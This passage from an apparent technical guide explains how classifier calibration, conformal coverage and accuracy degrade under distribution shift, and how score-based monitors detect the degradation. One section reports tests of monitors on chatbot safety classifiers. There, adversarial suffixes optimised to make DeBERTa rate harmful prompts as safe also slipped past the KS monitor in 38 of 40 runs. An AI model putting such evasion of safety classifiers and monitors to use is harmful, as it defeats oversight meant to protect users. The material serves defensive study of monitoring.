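Coverage with a frozen threshold follows the same formula. If prediction sets cover 99% of sound parts and 81% of cracked ones, coverage is 90% when the classes are equally common. It rises to 97.2% when 10% of parts are cracked and falls to 82.8% when 90% are cracked.

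In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured these effects on 30 medical imaging tasks. They tested each network on data with equally common classes, then on samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Class-wise calibration error generally increased with the imbalance, while AUROC was unaffected. At the highest imbalance, accuracy differed from its original value by up to 18 percentage points, depending on the task, so an accuracy chart would have shown some of these shifts.

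Godau and colleagues correct the scores by dividing the logits by a temperature and adding a separate constant for each class. They fit the temperature and constants without labels from the new setting, by reweighting the old calibration data so that each class counts as much as it would in the new population. This kept calibration error close to zero, even when their estimates of the new class frequencies were slightly wrong, and lowered the error rate by an average of 25% relative to uncorrected scores. The method assumes that each class still looks the same in the new setting, and they recommend checking the result on real data from there.

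A correction like this can change the predicted labels in ways a team may not want. On the belt, both corrected crack probabilities are below 50%, so the predicted label becomes "sound" for every part. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the labels no longer identify any cracks. The corrected probabilities are still useful to a factory that inspects every part with a crack probability above 5%.

### When ranking should change and when calibration should

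Label shift changes calibration but not AUROC, and other shifts do the reverse. Van Amsterdam argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2025) that the effect depends on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs.

In a typical diagnosis, the condition causes the features, as when a crack causes a dark line in a photograph. The condition can therefore become more or less common and still look the same. When that happens, calibration changes but AUROC does not, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are distributed within each class.

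In a typical prognosis, the features cause the outcome, as when age and cholesterol affect the risk of a heart attack. Another clinic may see older patients, but the risk at a given age and cholesterol level stays the same. A model that gives the right risk for every combination of features will therefore remain calibrated. Its AUROC will change, because patients are easier to rank when their risks are far apart. For example, if everyone's risk is close to 50%, even perfect probabilities rank patients poorly.

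One of van Amsterdam's simulations shows the diagnostic case. A test result follows a bell curve centred on 1 in people with the disease and on 0 in healthy people, with the same spread. The AUROC is about 0.76 however common the disease is. A result of 0.5 is equally likely in both groups, so it leaves the probability of disease at the base rate. A model trained where 20% of people have the disease would give a patient with that result a risk of 20%, even in a hospital where half the patients have the disease and the true risk is 50%.

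The proof for prognosis requires the model's probabilities to be correct for every combination of features, which is stricter than ordinary calibration. The earlier model gives every part a confidence of 0.84, although it is right on 95% of simple parts and 73% of hard ones. It is calibrated when the two kinds are equally common. If simple parts increase to 75% of the total, accuracy rises to 89.5% and the model becomes underconfident by 5.5 points, even though the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. Real models rarely meet the stricter requirement, so some loss of calibration is likely in prognosis too.

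Van Amsterdam tested the account on 1,170 validation studies of 342 models for cardiovascular disease, comparing each model's AUROC on new patients with its original value. The variance of the relative change was 8.2 times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This fits the prediction, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models. The data included no measure of calibration, so van Amsterdam could not test the claim that calibration is more stable in prognosis.

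The kidney-injury models lost calibration while their AUROC held, which seems to contradict the account. Since they predict a future event, we would expect the reverse. The likely reason is that more than the mix of patients changed. Guan and colleagues attribute the lost calibration partly to changes in the relation between the predictors and the outcome. This concept shift can ruin calibration without changing any of the model's outputs. EuroSCORE probably had the same problem, since its predicted risks rose while fewer patients died.

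Van Amsterdam argues that if a model's AUROC and calibration are both stable across several hospitals, the hospitals may have had similar patients. For a diagnostic model, a stable AUROC is more reassuring when calibration changes, because the change means that the patients differed.

### When accuracy falls too

Most changes to the quality of an image make it harder to classify, so accuracy usually falls along with calibration. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on satellite and aerial images. They took 16 image models, most of them pretrained, kept their weights fixed and trained a small classifier on top of each. Then they added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Averaged over the 16 models and four datasets, the results include:

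| Test images | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 4% |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 66% | 13% |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 35% |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 50% |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 15% | 59% |

Under motion blur, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, about a fifth of its value, while ECE more than tripled. Calibration therefore worsened more in relative terms, but almost any alarm would catch an accuracy drop that large. Under cloud and sensor noise, accuracy and calibration both collapsed.

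Almost all the models became overconfident. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed ECE, so mean confidence was at least 80% on clean images and at most 69% under cloud of severity 3. Confidence therefore fell by at least 11 points, but possibly by much less than accuracy, which fell by 50 points.

Accuracy was a poor guide to how much calibration a particular model would lose. Eight of the models had learned from satellite or aerial images, and seven from ordinary photographs. On clean images, the two groups had nearly the same accuracy (84.7% and 83.9%) and ECE (3.4% and 3.8%). Under cloud of severity 3, ECE was 40% for the satellite group and 24% for the photograph group, although neither group was clearly more accurate under corruption. The models' ECE rankings on clean images and under cloud were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.07).

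Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite models' internal representations change too little when an image is degraded, so the confidence of the classifier on top doesn't fall. Their measurements are consistent with this but show only a correlation. The representations of one satellite model, Panopticon, barely changed, yet it was the least overconfident of all by one of their measures.

The collapse also made confidence less useful for deciding which images to hand to a person. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. As the corruption got worse, too many of the errors had high confidence, so this gain shrank towards zero and became slightly negative for a few models.

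#### Kidney-disease models at another hospital

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, reports an even more complete collapse. Five kinds of model learned to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients in Vellore, India, and then classified 97 patients from a Boston hospital. After recalibration, the results were:

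| | Test patients from Vellore | Patients from Boston |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| ECE | 0.000–0.022 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Coverage (90% target) | 80–98% | 21–25% |

In Boston, every logistic regression prediction set contained exactly one label, so the model's accuracy equaled its coverage of 23.7%. Its accuracy in Vellore had been 77.0%. Of the 97 Boston patients, 23 (23.7%) had kidney disease, so the model probably diagnosed it in everyone.

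An accuracy check on even a few dozen labelled patients would have stopped this deployment. The study is also weak evidence about what ordinarily happens when a model moves between hospitals, because Boston had no record of seven of the 24 features. Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore and describes this as a stress test. The disease was much rarer in Boston (23.7% of patients against 62.5%), but a change in prevalence alone would have left AUROC near 1, so the missing features and other differences between the two groups must account for much of the drop in performance.

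### Coverage during the pandemic

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) followed eight classifiers through the same real event. Each predicted one field of a company's orders, such as the payment terms or the shipping point. All were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and were trained on orders from before February 2020. Lee used half the orders from February to July 2020 to set a threshold for 90% coverage with APS, which adds up the scores from the top class down to the label. The table compares coverage on the other half with coverage after July. Coverage is averaged over 50 training runs, and the last two columns come from a separate set of 10 runs.

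| Field to predict | Coverage, February–July | Coverage after July | Change in ECE | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | +0.63 | −1.98 |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | +0.41 | −0.75 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | +0.18 | −1.27 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | +0.07 | +0.47 |
| Delivery terms (per item) | 95.0% | 83.7% | – | – |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | +0.13 | +0.18 |
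| Delivery terms (per order) | 95.5% | 87.0% | +0.35 | +0.36 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | +0.10 | +0.03 |

The classifier with the larger rise in ECE had the smaller fall in coverage, so a team using ECE to judge whether its prediction sets still worked would have worried about the wrong classifier. ECE rose by 0.35 for delivery terms per order, where coverage fell by 8.5 points, and by only half as much for the sales group, where coverage fell by 71 points.

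The size of the score shift was no better a guide to the change in coverage. For the sales office, Lee compared the true-label scores from calibration with those after July, and the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.994, close to the maximum of 1. Coverage barely changed, because the scores had hardly moved relative to the threshold. Payment terms and plant had nearly equal gaps of about 0.75 and 0.74, but coverage fell by 77 points for one and 11 for the other.

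Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how evenly the scores are spread over the classes, and is zero when one class has the whole score. It fell in the three classifiers that lost most of their coverage, meaning their scores had become more concentrated. A check for rising entropy would therefore have missed these failures.

Lee's comparison concentrates on coverage, ECE and entropy, so it is harder to know how accuracy changed. Low coverage alone does not prove low accuracy, because with APS a very high score for the top class can put even a correct label above the threshold. But for payment terms, ECE after July was at least 0.63 while the scores had become more concentrated. If this was overconfidence throughout, as seems likely, accuracy was at most 37%. Lee also describes the worst cases as confident misclassification. The payment-terms result is therefore weak evidence that coverage can collapse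 under a shift in the inputs while accuracy holds.

The classifiers for shipping condition and sales group relied most on the sales document number. Only about 2% of these numbers appeared both before and after the split, so the classifiers had almost never seen the value of their most important input. The classifier for the sales office relied on the sales organisation, where the overlap was 61%. Across the eight tasks, coverage fell further when a single feature dominated the predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation was much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43), so reliance on a single feature may be a useful warning sign only for boosted trees.

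When Lee repeated the test on data from 2018 and 2019, coverage fell by at most two points, so new document numbers alone cannot explain the failures. Results for some tasks also varied a lot between training runs. For the shipping point, coverage after July averaged 72.7%, but the median was 89.9%, so at least half the runs came close to the target and a few failed badly.

### Why a temperature fitted on clean data often fails

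Temperature scaling worked well in earlier examples because the labelled data used to set the temperature resembled the data in use. When the inputs change, the right temperature usually changes too.

Suppose every part on the belt has logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the classifier is right 66.5% of the time. Its confidence at a temperature of 1 is 0.665, so it is calibrated. Then dust settles on the lens. The logits stay the same but accuracy falls to 50.6%, so the classifier is overconfident by about 16 points. Raising the temperature to 2 would lower its confidence to 0.506 and restore calibration, but the team cannot find that temperature from clean photographs. If the team kept the temperature at 2, the classifier would be underconfident by about 16 points whenever the lens was clean. If some cameras are dusty and others are clean, no single temperature calibrates both, because their identical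 logits always give the same confidence.

Lehmann and colleagues found this pattern when they fitted a temperature for each model on 400 clean images. Under cloud of severity 3, scaling raised the average ECE of the satellite models from 40.0% to 40.3%, and that of the models trained on ordinary photographs from 24.1% to 25.1%. Some individual models changed more. Scaling lowered the ECE of Prithvi, a satellite model, by 6.6 points, but raised the ECE of Swin-Tiny, the best-calibrated model under that much cloud, by 6.9 points, from about 9% to 16%. The rise would be expected if Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images, because the fitted temperature would then sharpen its scores, and sharper scores worsen calibration once accuracy has fallen.

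Ovadia and colleagues reported a similar failure in 2019. With temperature scaling, ECE was low on clean and lightly corrupted images but rose steeply with stronger corruption. Temperature scaling was still better than no adjustment on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ensembles, which average the scores of several separately trained networks, did better under corruption, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In the satellite tests, ensembles of five small classifiers on the same fixed model helped only partly, and they made some models worse under the heaviest cloud.

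Temperature scaling fails under label shift for a different reason. In the example with 10% cracked parts, the crack scores of 0.8 and 0.2 should both fall, to 0.31 and 0.027. A temperature moves both scores towards 0.5 or both away from it, so one rises when the other falls. Godau and colleagues therefore add a constant for each class, which can lower every crack score.

A method that improves calibration under shift can worsen it on ordinary inputs. Lehmann and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that takes into account many functions that could fit the training data rather than just one. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%.

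## Monitoring score distributions without labels

A team needs true labels to measure accuracy, calibration or coverage, and labels often arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health classifier that handles 300 cases a day while its inputs drift. When labels arrived immediately, an alarm on precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) went off soon after performance began to fall. When labels arrived a month late, the alarm did not go off during the simulated period of about 33 days. The model's scores are available immediately for every input, so a team can monitor them while waiting for labels.

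Setting up a label-free monitor takes five steps:

1. Store reference outputs. Save all the scores for a few thousand inputs from a period when labels showed that the model worked well. Store a new reference after any deliberate change to the serving configuration.
2. Choose a statistic that compares recent outputs with the reference.
3. Choose a window, which is the number of recent outputs to compare.
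4. Set the alarm level by running the monitor on unchanged data and recording how high the statistic goes by chance.
5. Correct for repeated tests, because a monitor that runs every day on every class has many chances to raise a false alarm.

### What each statistic detects

Mean confidence is the simplest statistic, but it misses changes that cancel out. If confidence rises by 0.1 on half the parts and falls by 0.1 on the other half, the mean stays the same. A KS test on the confidences would detect this change because it compares the whole distributions.

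Entropy also depends on the scores of the lower-ranked classes. Scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67, while scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95, although the confidence is 0.6 in both cases. Neither confidence nor entropy depends on which class ranked first. Predicted-class frequencies depend only on that, so they don't change if the scores shift but the predictions stay the same. The full softmax vector contains both kinds of information, and a team can monitor it with a separate KS test for each class.

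The two-class belt classifier from the previous section shows the differences. It gives every part a crack score of 0.8 or 0.2 and is right 80% of the time on both classes. With half the parts cracked and a 90% coverage target, the conformal threshold is 0.8, so every prediction set contains both labels. The table shows three changes, each made on its own: cracked parts fall from 50% to 10% of the total, someone lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, and the factory tightens its standard so that a random fifth of the sound parts now count as cracked.

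| | Fewer cracked parts | Lower temperature | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Mean entropy | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Share predicted "cracked" | 50% → 26% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |
| KS gap in the crack score | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Labels per set | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Coverage | 100% → 100% | 100% → 80% | 100% → 100% |
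| Accuracy | 80% → 80% | 80% → 80% | 80% → 74% |

The KS test on the crack score detects the first two changes, neither of which affects accuracy. The third change does affect accuracy, but no label-free statistic detects it. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) give the general reason in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*: concept shift alone leaves the inputs unchanged, so a check without labels cannot detect it.

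The team can compute set size without true labels by counting the candidate labels whose nonconformity scores are at or below the frozen threshold. The nonconformity score of the true label can't be computed without true labels, and neither can the KS gaps that Lee reported for the order classifiers. The nonconformity score of the predicted label is one minus the confidence, so it is available immediately but adds nothing to a monitor that already tracks confidence.

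Set size can also prove, without labels, that coverage has fallen. An empty set cannot contain the true label, so coverage is at most the share of sets that are not empty. If 30% of recent sets are empty, coverage on the recent inputs is at most 70%. Counting empty sets would have immediately revealed the total loss of coverage in the earlier model with 95% accuracy. But coverage can also fall without producing empty sets. When the 70% accurate model lost coverage, every set still had one label, and the only warning was the drop from two labels to one.

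### KS(conf): a test on confidences

Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, proposed a monitor for image classifiers that uses only the confidence of each prediction. It works as follows:

1. While an expert can confirm that conditions are normal, run the classifier on a large set of images and sort the confidences.
2. For each new batch of m images, replace each confidence with the share of reference confidences below it. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
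3. Compute the KS statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the shares and that of an even spread.
4. Raise an alarm if the gap exceeds √(−½ ln(α/2) / m), where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate per batch. For 1,000 images and a rate of 1%, the limit is 0.051.
5. After an alarm, divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and show the operator some images from the fullest bin, since unusual inputs are likely to have collected there.

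The alarm limit does not depend on the shape of the original confidence distribution, so a team can change the false-alarm rate without going back to the reference data. The formula assumes that the reference set is much larger than the batch.

Sun and Lampert tested this on five networks trained on ImageNet, using batches of 1,000 images and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The new images either showed one of ten kinds of animal missing from the training classes or came from videos. KS(conf) detected the change in every batch. A test for a fall in mean confidence never detected the batches of bobcats, because the networks were more confident on them than on ordinary images. A two-sided version detected the bobcat batches but missed 35% of the sheep batches.

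Confidence can even rise when the input is meaningless. One of the networks, NASNetAlarge, was more confident on images of random black and white pixels than on real photographs, and it labelled all the random images "window screen". An alarm that responds only to low confidence would miss them. Checking the images with the lowest confidence after an alarm can also mislead. For bobcats and blue whales, this found fewer of the unfamiliar images than picking at random.

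Sun and Lampert also tried monitoring predicted-class frequencies with a chi-squared test, which compares the count in each class with the expected count. It raised far too many false alarms on ImageNet. The test is usually considered reliable when at least five inputs are expected in each class, so with 1,000 equally common classes it would need batches of at least 5,000 images. The problem is therefore that ImageNet has too many classes for the batch size, and a classifier with three classes need not have it.

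### Black-box shift detection

Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed black-box shift detection in 2018 to detect label shift from a classifier's predictions. The method relies on the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for inputs of each true class. Under label shift these rates stay fixed, so how often the classifier predicts each class depends only on how common the true classes are.

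For the two-class belt classifier, with π as the share of parts that are cracked:

share predicted "cracked" = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π)

If the predicted share falls to 26%, the only solution is π = 0.10. So we can use the predictions to detect a change in class frequencies and to calculate the new frequencies, which the Bayes' rule correction in the previous section requires. This works only if the confusion matrix is invertible, meaning that different class frequencies always produce different predicted frequencies. A classifier that predicted "cracked" for half of each class would fail this condition, because its predicted share would be 50% regardless of the true share.

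Moreo's *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) traces the same correction, called "adjusted classify and count", to work by Forman in 2008.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, extended the method to other kinds of shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then altered test images with noise, rotations, missing classes and adversarial changes. One version of their monitor ran a KS test on each class's softmax score, and another ran a chi-squared test on the predicted classes. Each had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows how often they detected a shift, averaged over all the alterations:

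| Images in the test sample | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax scores | 47% | 47% | 65% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted classes | 12% | 22% | 40% | 46% | 57% |

The softmax version was the best overall of the methods tested, including tests on the raw pixels, but its detection rate varied widely between alterations. With 1,000 images, it detected the strongest rotations and other geometric changes 97% of the time, the removal of images of one class 40% of the time, and the weakest noise 10% of the time.

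Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) later ran similar comparisons on ImageNet in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. KS tests on softmax scores remained very effective with a stronger network, but the paper's own method did better overall. For each of several confidence thresholds fixed in advance, it calculates a bound that the share of inputs above the threshold should rarely violate if the data has not changed. Monitoring then only requires counting the inputs above each threshold, which made the method about 100,000 times faster than the best alternative.

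That count is closely related to set size. In the basic conformal method, a set is empty exactly when confidence is below one minus the threshold, so the share of non-empty sets is the share of inputs with confidence at or above that value. A team that already produces prediction sets can therefore monitor this share with almost no extra work.

### Window size

With n reference outputs and m recent ones, a KS test at false-alarm rate α raises an alarm when the gap exceeds:

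critical gap = √(−½ ln(α/2)) · √(1/n + 1/m)

For a rate of 5%, the first factor is 1.358. With equal numbers of outputs on each side, the critical gaps are:

| Outputs on each side | Critical KS gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 |

When the test compares confidences, the gap is the largest change in the share of inputs below any confidence cut-off. A gap of 0.006 means that the share of cases going to a person has changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, wherever a team has set its fixed confidence threshold. Few teams would want an alarm for a change that small, but with 100,000 outputs in each sample, the test raises one whenever the gap is even slightly larger than 0.006.

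With large samples, a test can therefore detect even a trivial change. When Rabanser and colleagues compared MNIST's original training and test sets, their method detected a shift. The main cause seemed to be that the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, which did not harm the classifier.

The alarm level for a busy service should depend on the size of change that matters. If reviewers can handle a rise of three percentage points in the share of cases they review, an alarm at a gap of 0.03 is more useful than one at 0.006. Testing a smaller sample would also reduce alarms, but only by making the estimate of the gap less precise.

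Low-traffic systems have the opposite problem, because a monitor that compares 100 outputs with another 100 will usually miss a 10-percentage-point change in the share of cases below a threshold. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares two monitoring libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on aerial images and finds that larger windows generally improve detection. But at 100 parts a day, a window of 1,000 parts takes ten days to fill.

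The best window length depends on the kind of change the team expects. If the scores suddenly change completely, then after s new inputs a sliding window of w outputs contains a fraction s/w of new scores, so the gap is about s/w. When the reference is as long as the window, the critical gap is proportional to 1/√w, so the number of new inputs needed for an alarm is proportional to √w. Short windows therefore detect large, sudden changes sooner. But if only 10% of the traffic changes, the true gap cannot exceed 0.10, which a short window has little chance of detecting.

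### Setting the alarm level

The formula above gives the critical gap for a single test. A team that tests once a day at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect 1.5 false alarms in a month, and it has a 79% chance of at least one if the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. This has little effect on the critical gap, which depends on the logarithm of the rate. With 1,000 outputs on each side, the gap rises from 0.061 for a single test to 0.077 for ten classes and 0.103 for 1,000 classes. For ten classes tested every day for a year, it is 0.109. This helps explain why Rabanser and colleagues found, to their surprise, that separate corrected tests on each class did about as well as one test on all the scores together.

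Simulation is a better way to set the alarm threshold when windows overlap, because consecutive tests then share most of their data. The team cuts unchanged data into many streams, each as long as the period over which it wants to limit false alarms. It runs the monitor on every stream, records the highest value in each, and sets the threshold at, for example, the 95th percentile of those values. This threshold accounts for the repeated tests, so the team doesn't need a separate correction for time.

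Default alarm levels can fail badly. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that had not changed. The tests compared input features rather than scores, but the same statistics are common for both. One was the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin before (e) and after (a):

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

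With ten bins and the usual alarm level of 0.2, PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on 12 days at 150, and on fewer than two days at 200. Chance alone explains much of this false alarm rate. When the reference sample is large, the average PSI of unchanged data is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the batch size. For 50 records that is 0.18, close to the alarm level even without drift.

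The KS test raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 on average. Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the detailed results show the same number with and without it.

The unchanged data in a simulation must resemble real traffic, including its order. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tests detectors that use labels, but the same concern applies here. With alarm levels set on shuffled data, 68% to 99% of runs on two real streams in their original order raised an alarm with no fault introduced, because ordinary drift within the streams was enough to trigger one. Setting the levels on data in its original order removed these alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all the introduced faults.

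### Safety classifiers: 800 configurations

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports one of the larger recent tests of score monitoring. It covers safety classifiers, which judge whether a prompt to a chatbot is harmful. Leong tested 800 configurations, one for each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. In each configuration, Leong ran a KS monitor on the classifier's scores for 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind.

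The monitor used the first 100 or 200 scores as its reference and compared them with a sliding window of the same length. Leong set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of the maximum KS gap over 50 simulated streams without a shift.

Every configuration eventually raised an alarm. In 68 of them (8.5%), the first alarm was false because it came before the shift. In 45, the monitor also raised an alarm on a matching stream with no shift. Seven configurations failed in both ways, which leaves 694 valid detections (86.8%). The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200, but the shorter window raised slightly more false alarms.

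The table gives the false-alarm rate on streams without a shift and the average delay, in prompts, for four of the five shifts:

| Classifier | False alarms | Paraphrased | Mixed-language | Known jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

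No classifier was the quickest to monitor for every shift, so the delay measured on one model doesn't reliably predict the delay on another. Each false-alarm rate covers only 500 prompts, so even a low rate can produce frequent false alarms on a busy service. If a service handled 100,000 prompts a day, a rate of 3% per 500 would mean about six false alarms a day.

The detection rate shows that the monitor can notice a large change in the scores, but not that it can notice a failing classifier. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were all harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have produced very different scores. In the fifth kind of shift, which hid harmful text in a long document, the software cut each text to 1,000 characters. For 200 of the 300 prompts, this removed all the harmful text, and the harmless text around it triggered the alarms.

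In a smaller test that came closer to a real failure, Leong used 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that an attacker had optimised until DeBERTa classified them as safe. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Most of the attacked prompts scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless prompts, so the classifier's errors made its score distribution look normal. The small number of prompts also made detection harder. The same prompts raised Llama Guard's scores sharply, but the monitor still detected them in only 14 of 40 runs.

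DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five sources, including code and creative writing. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative sample reduced it to 2.6%.

The reference set should also be large. In tests where shifted prompts gradually rose to 30% of traffic, a monitor with 100 reference scores detected the shift in four of ten streams. With 500, its simulated alarm level fell from 0.292 to 0.187, and it detected the shift in all ten.

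For small, persistent changes, Leong also tried the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up small deviations over time instead of comparing windows:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ measures how far the latest score is from its usual average, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a set level. In simulations where 12% of prompts came from a new source, CUSUM detected the change in every stream, after an average of 88 prompts. The KS monitor detected it in 55% of streams, after an average of 1,421 prompts. When only 4% of prompts came from the new source, CUSUM took about 930 prompts.

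These simulations started CUSUM exactly when the shift began and drew scores from an idealised curve. On the mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate was nearly 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not explain the difference. CUSUM may be a useful addition for slow leaks, but only after a team has checked the false-alarm rate on its own traffic.

### A decision-model monitor

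Leong's shifts changed both the wording of the prompts and the mix of harmful and harmless ones, so it is hard to tell what each statistic would miss. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares several statistics on separate kinds of shift. It uses decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each option on a list, for example to route a customer's message.

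Each test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 from a shifted source. The shifts were new subject areas, requests that none of the offered topics covered, a change in how common each class was, and altered lists of options. Saeed and colleagues set each alarm level on 200 simulated streams so that at most 5% would raise a false alarm. The table gives the detection rates for the larger model, Qwen3-4B, with the average delay in items in brackets:

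| Statistic | New subject | Uncovered requests | Class frequencies | Altered options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (CUSUM) | 97% (22) | 94% (70) | 0% | 8% (88) | 5% |
| Entropy (CUSUM) | 6% (103) | 0% | 0% | 5% (110) | 4% |
| Learned risk score (KS) | 99% (16) | 96% (10) | 0% | 33% (127) | 7% |
| Predicted classes (chi-squared) | 94% (10) | 98% (10) | 99% (36) | 64% (89) | 10% |

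The risk score in the third row uses the model's confidence, its entropy and a few other signals to predict whether the model is wrong. It missed the change in class frequencies completely, as did confidence and entropy. Each input still looked ordinary and the model was as confident as before, just as in the belt example when cracked parts became rarer. Only the predicted classes revealed the change. Testing the softmax scores class by class would probably have detected it too, but Saeed and colleagues did not try this.

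The chi-squared test worked here with windows of only 50 items, although it had failed on ImageNet. The lists of options were much shorter than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the alarm threshold came from simulation instead of the standard formula. The test raised false alarms on five of 50 streams (10%), which is above the 5% target but could be due to chance alone.

Entropy did much worse than confidence, even on new subjects. This may be because Saeed and colleagues divide entropy by its maximum for the number of options. Some new subjects had 20 or 77 options instead of two to four, which made the maximum much higher, so an uncertain answer could still have low normalised entropy.

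Accuracy did not always fall when class frequencies changed. The smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, was right on 78.5% of ordinary items and about 90% of items with changed frequencies, because the items with changed frequencies came from an easier task. The larger model's accuracy was 91.4% on ordinary items, 91.3% with moderately unequal frequencies and 87.4% with very unequal ones. An alarm on predicted classes is therefore a reason to check the class-specific probabilities.

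### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods go further and use unlabelled scores to estimate accuracy itself. The simplest takes mean confidence as the estimate, which is right whenever overconfidence and underconfidence cancel on average. Moreo describes two refinements:

- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses labelled data to find a confidence threshold such that the share of inputs above it equals the model's accuracy. If accuracy is 84%, it picks the threshold that 84% of inputs exceed. In deployment, the share above that threshold is the estimate.
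- Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from mean confidence and learns a correction. The team builds many labelled samples that imitate the shifts it expects, then fits a regression from the change in mean confidence to the change in accuracy.

These methods work when confidence follows difficulty. In the earlier example, accuracy rose from 84% to 89.5% when the belt carried more simple parts. If the classifier's confidences were 0.95 for simple parts and 0.73 for hard ones, mean confidence would rise to 89.5% too. If the classifier gave every part a confidence of 0.84, the accuracy estimate would stay at 84%.

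Label-free accuracy estimates fail when calibration has changed, because a change in the scores can then alter the estimate even if accuracy stays the same. After Khan and Tiwari deleted ten of Laya's layers, its accuracy was still 85.5%, but mean confidence would have given an estimate of 26.1%. Subtracting the fall in confidence from the old accuracy, as a simple version of DoC might, would have given 21.1%. ATC with a threshold of 0.80 would have given at most 33%.

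An accuracy estimate based on mean confidence can also be too high, which is more dangerous. In the satellite tests by Lehmann and colleagues, average accuracy under moderately heavy cloud was 34%, but mean confidence was probably not far below 69%, so the estimate would have been about twice the true accuracy.

Better estimation methods cannot avoid this problem entirely. Moreo proves that estimating accuracy, calibrating scores and estimating class frequencies are equivalent problems when the data shift, so a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two. For example, if a method could correctly estimate accuracy on any group of inputs, a team could apply it to all the inputs with a confidence of 0.8, find that 60% of those predictions were right, and recalibrate 0.8 to 0.6. Estimating accuracy without labels therefore requires an assumption about the kind of shift, such as label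 shift or covariate shift, and a team cannot tell from the unlabelled scores alone which assumption holds.

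## Monitoring accuracy, calibration and coverage with labels

True labels let a team measure accuracy without assuming what kind of shift has occurred. But an accuracy curve based on too few labels can look flat while the classifier gets worse. Suppose a team labels 500 inputs a month and finds that 90% of the predictions are right. The 95% confidence interval is:

0.90 ± 1.96 · √(0.90 · 0.10 / 500) = 0.90 ± 0.026

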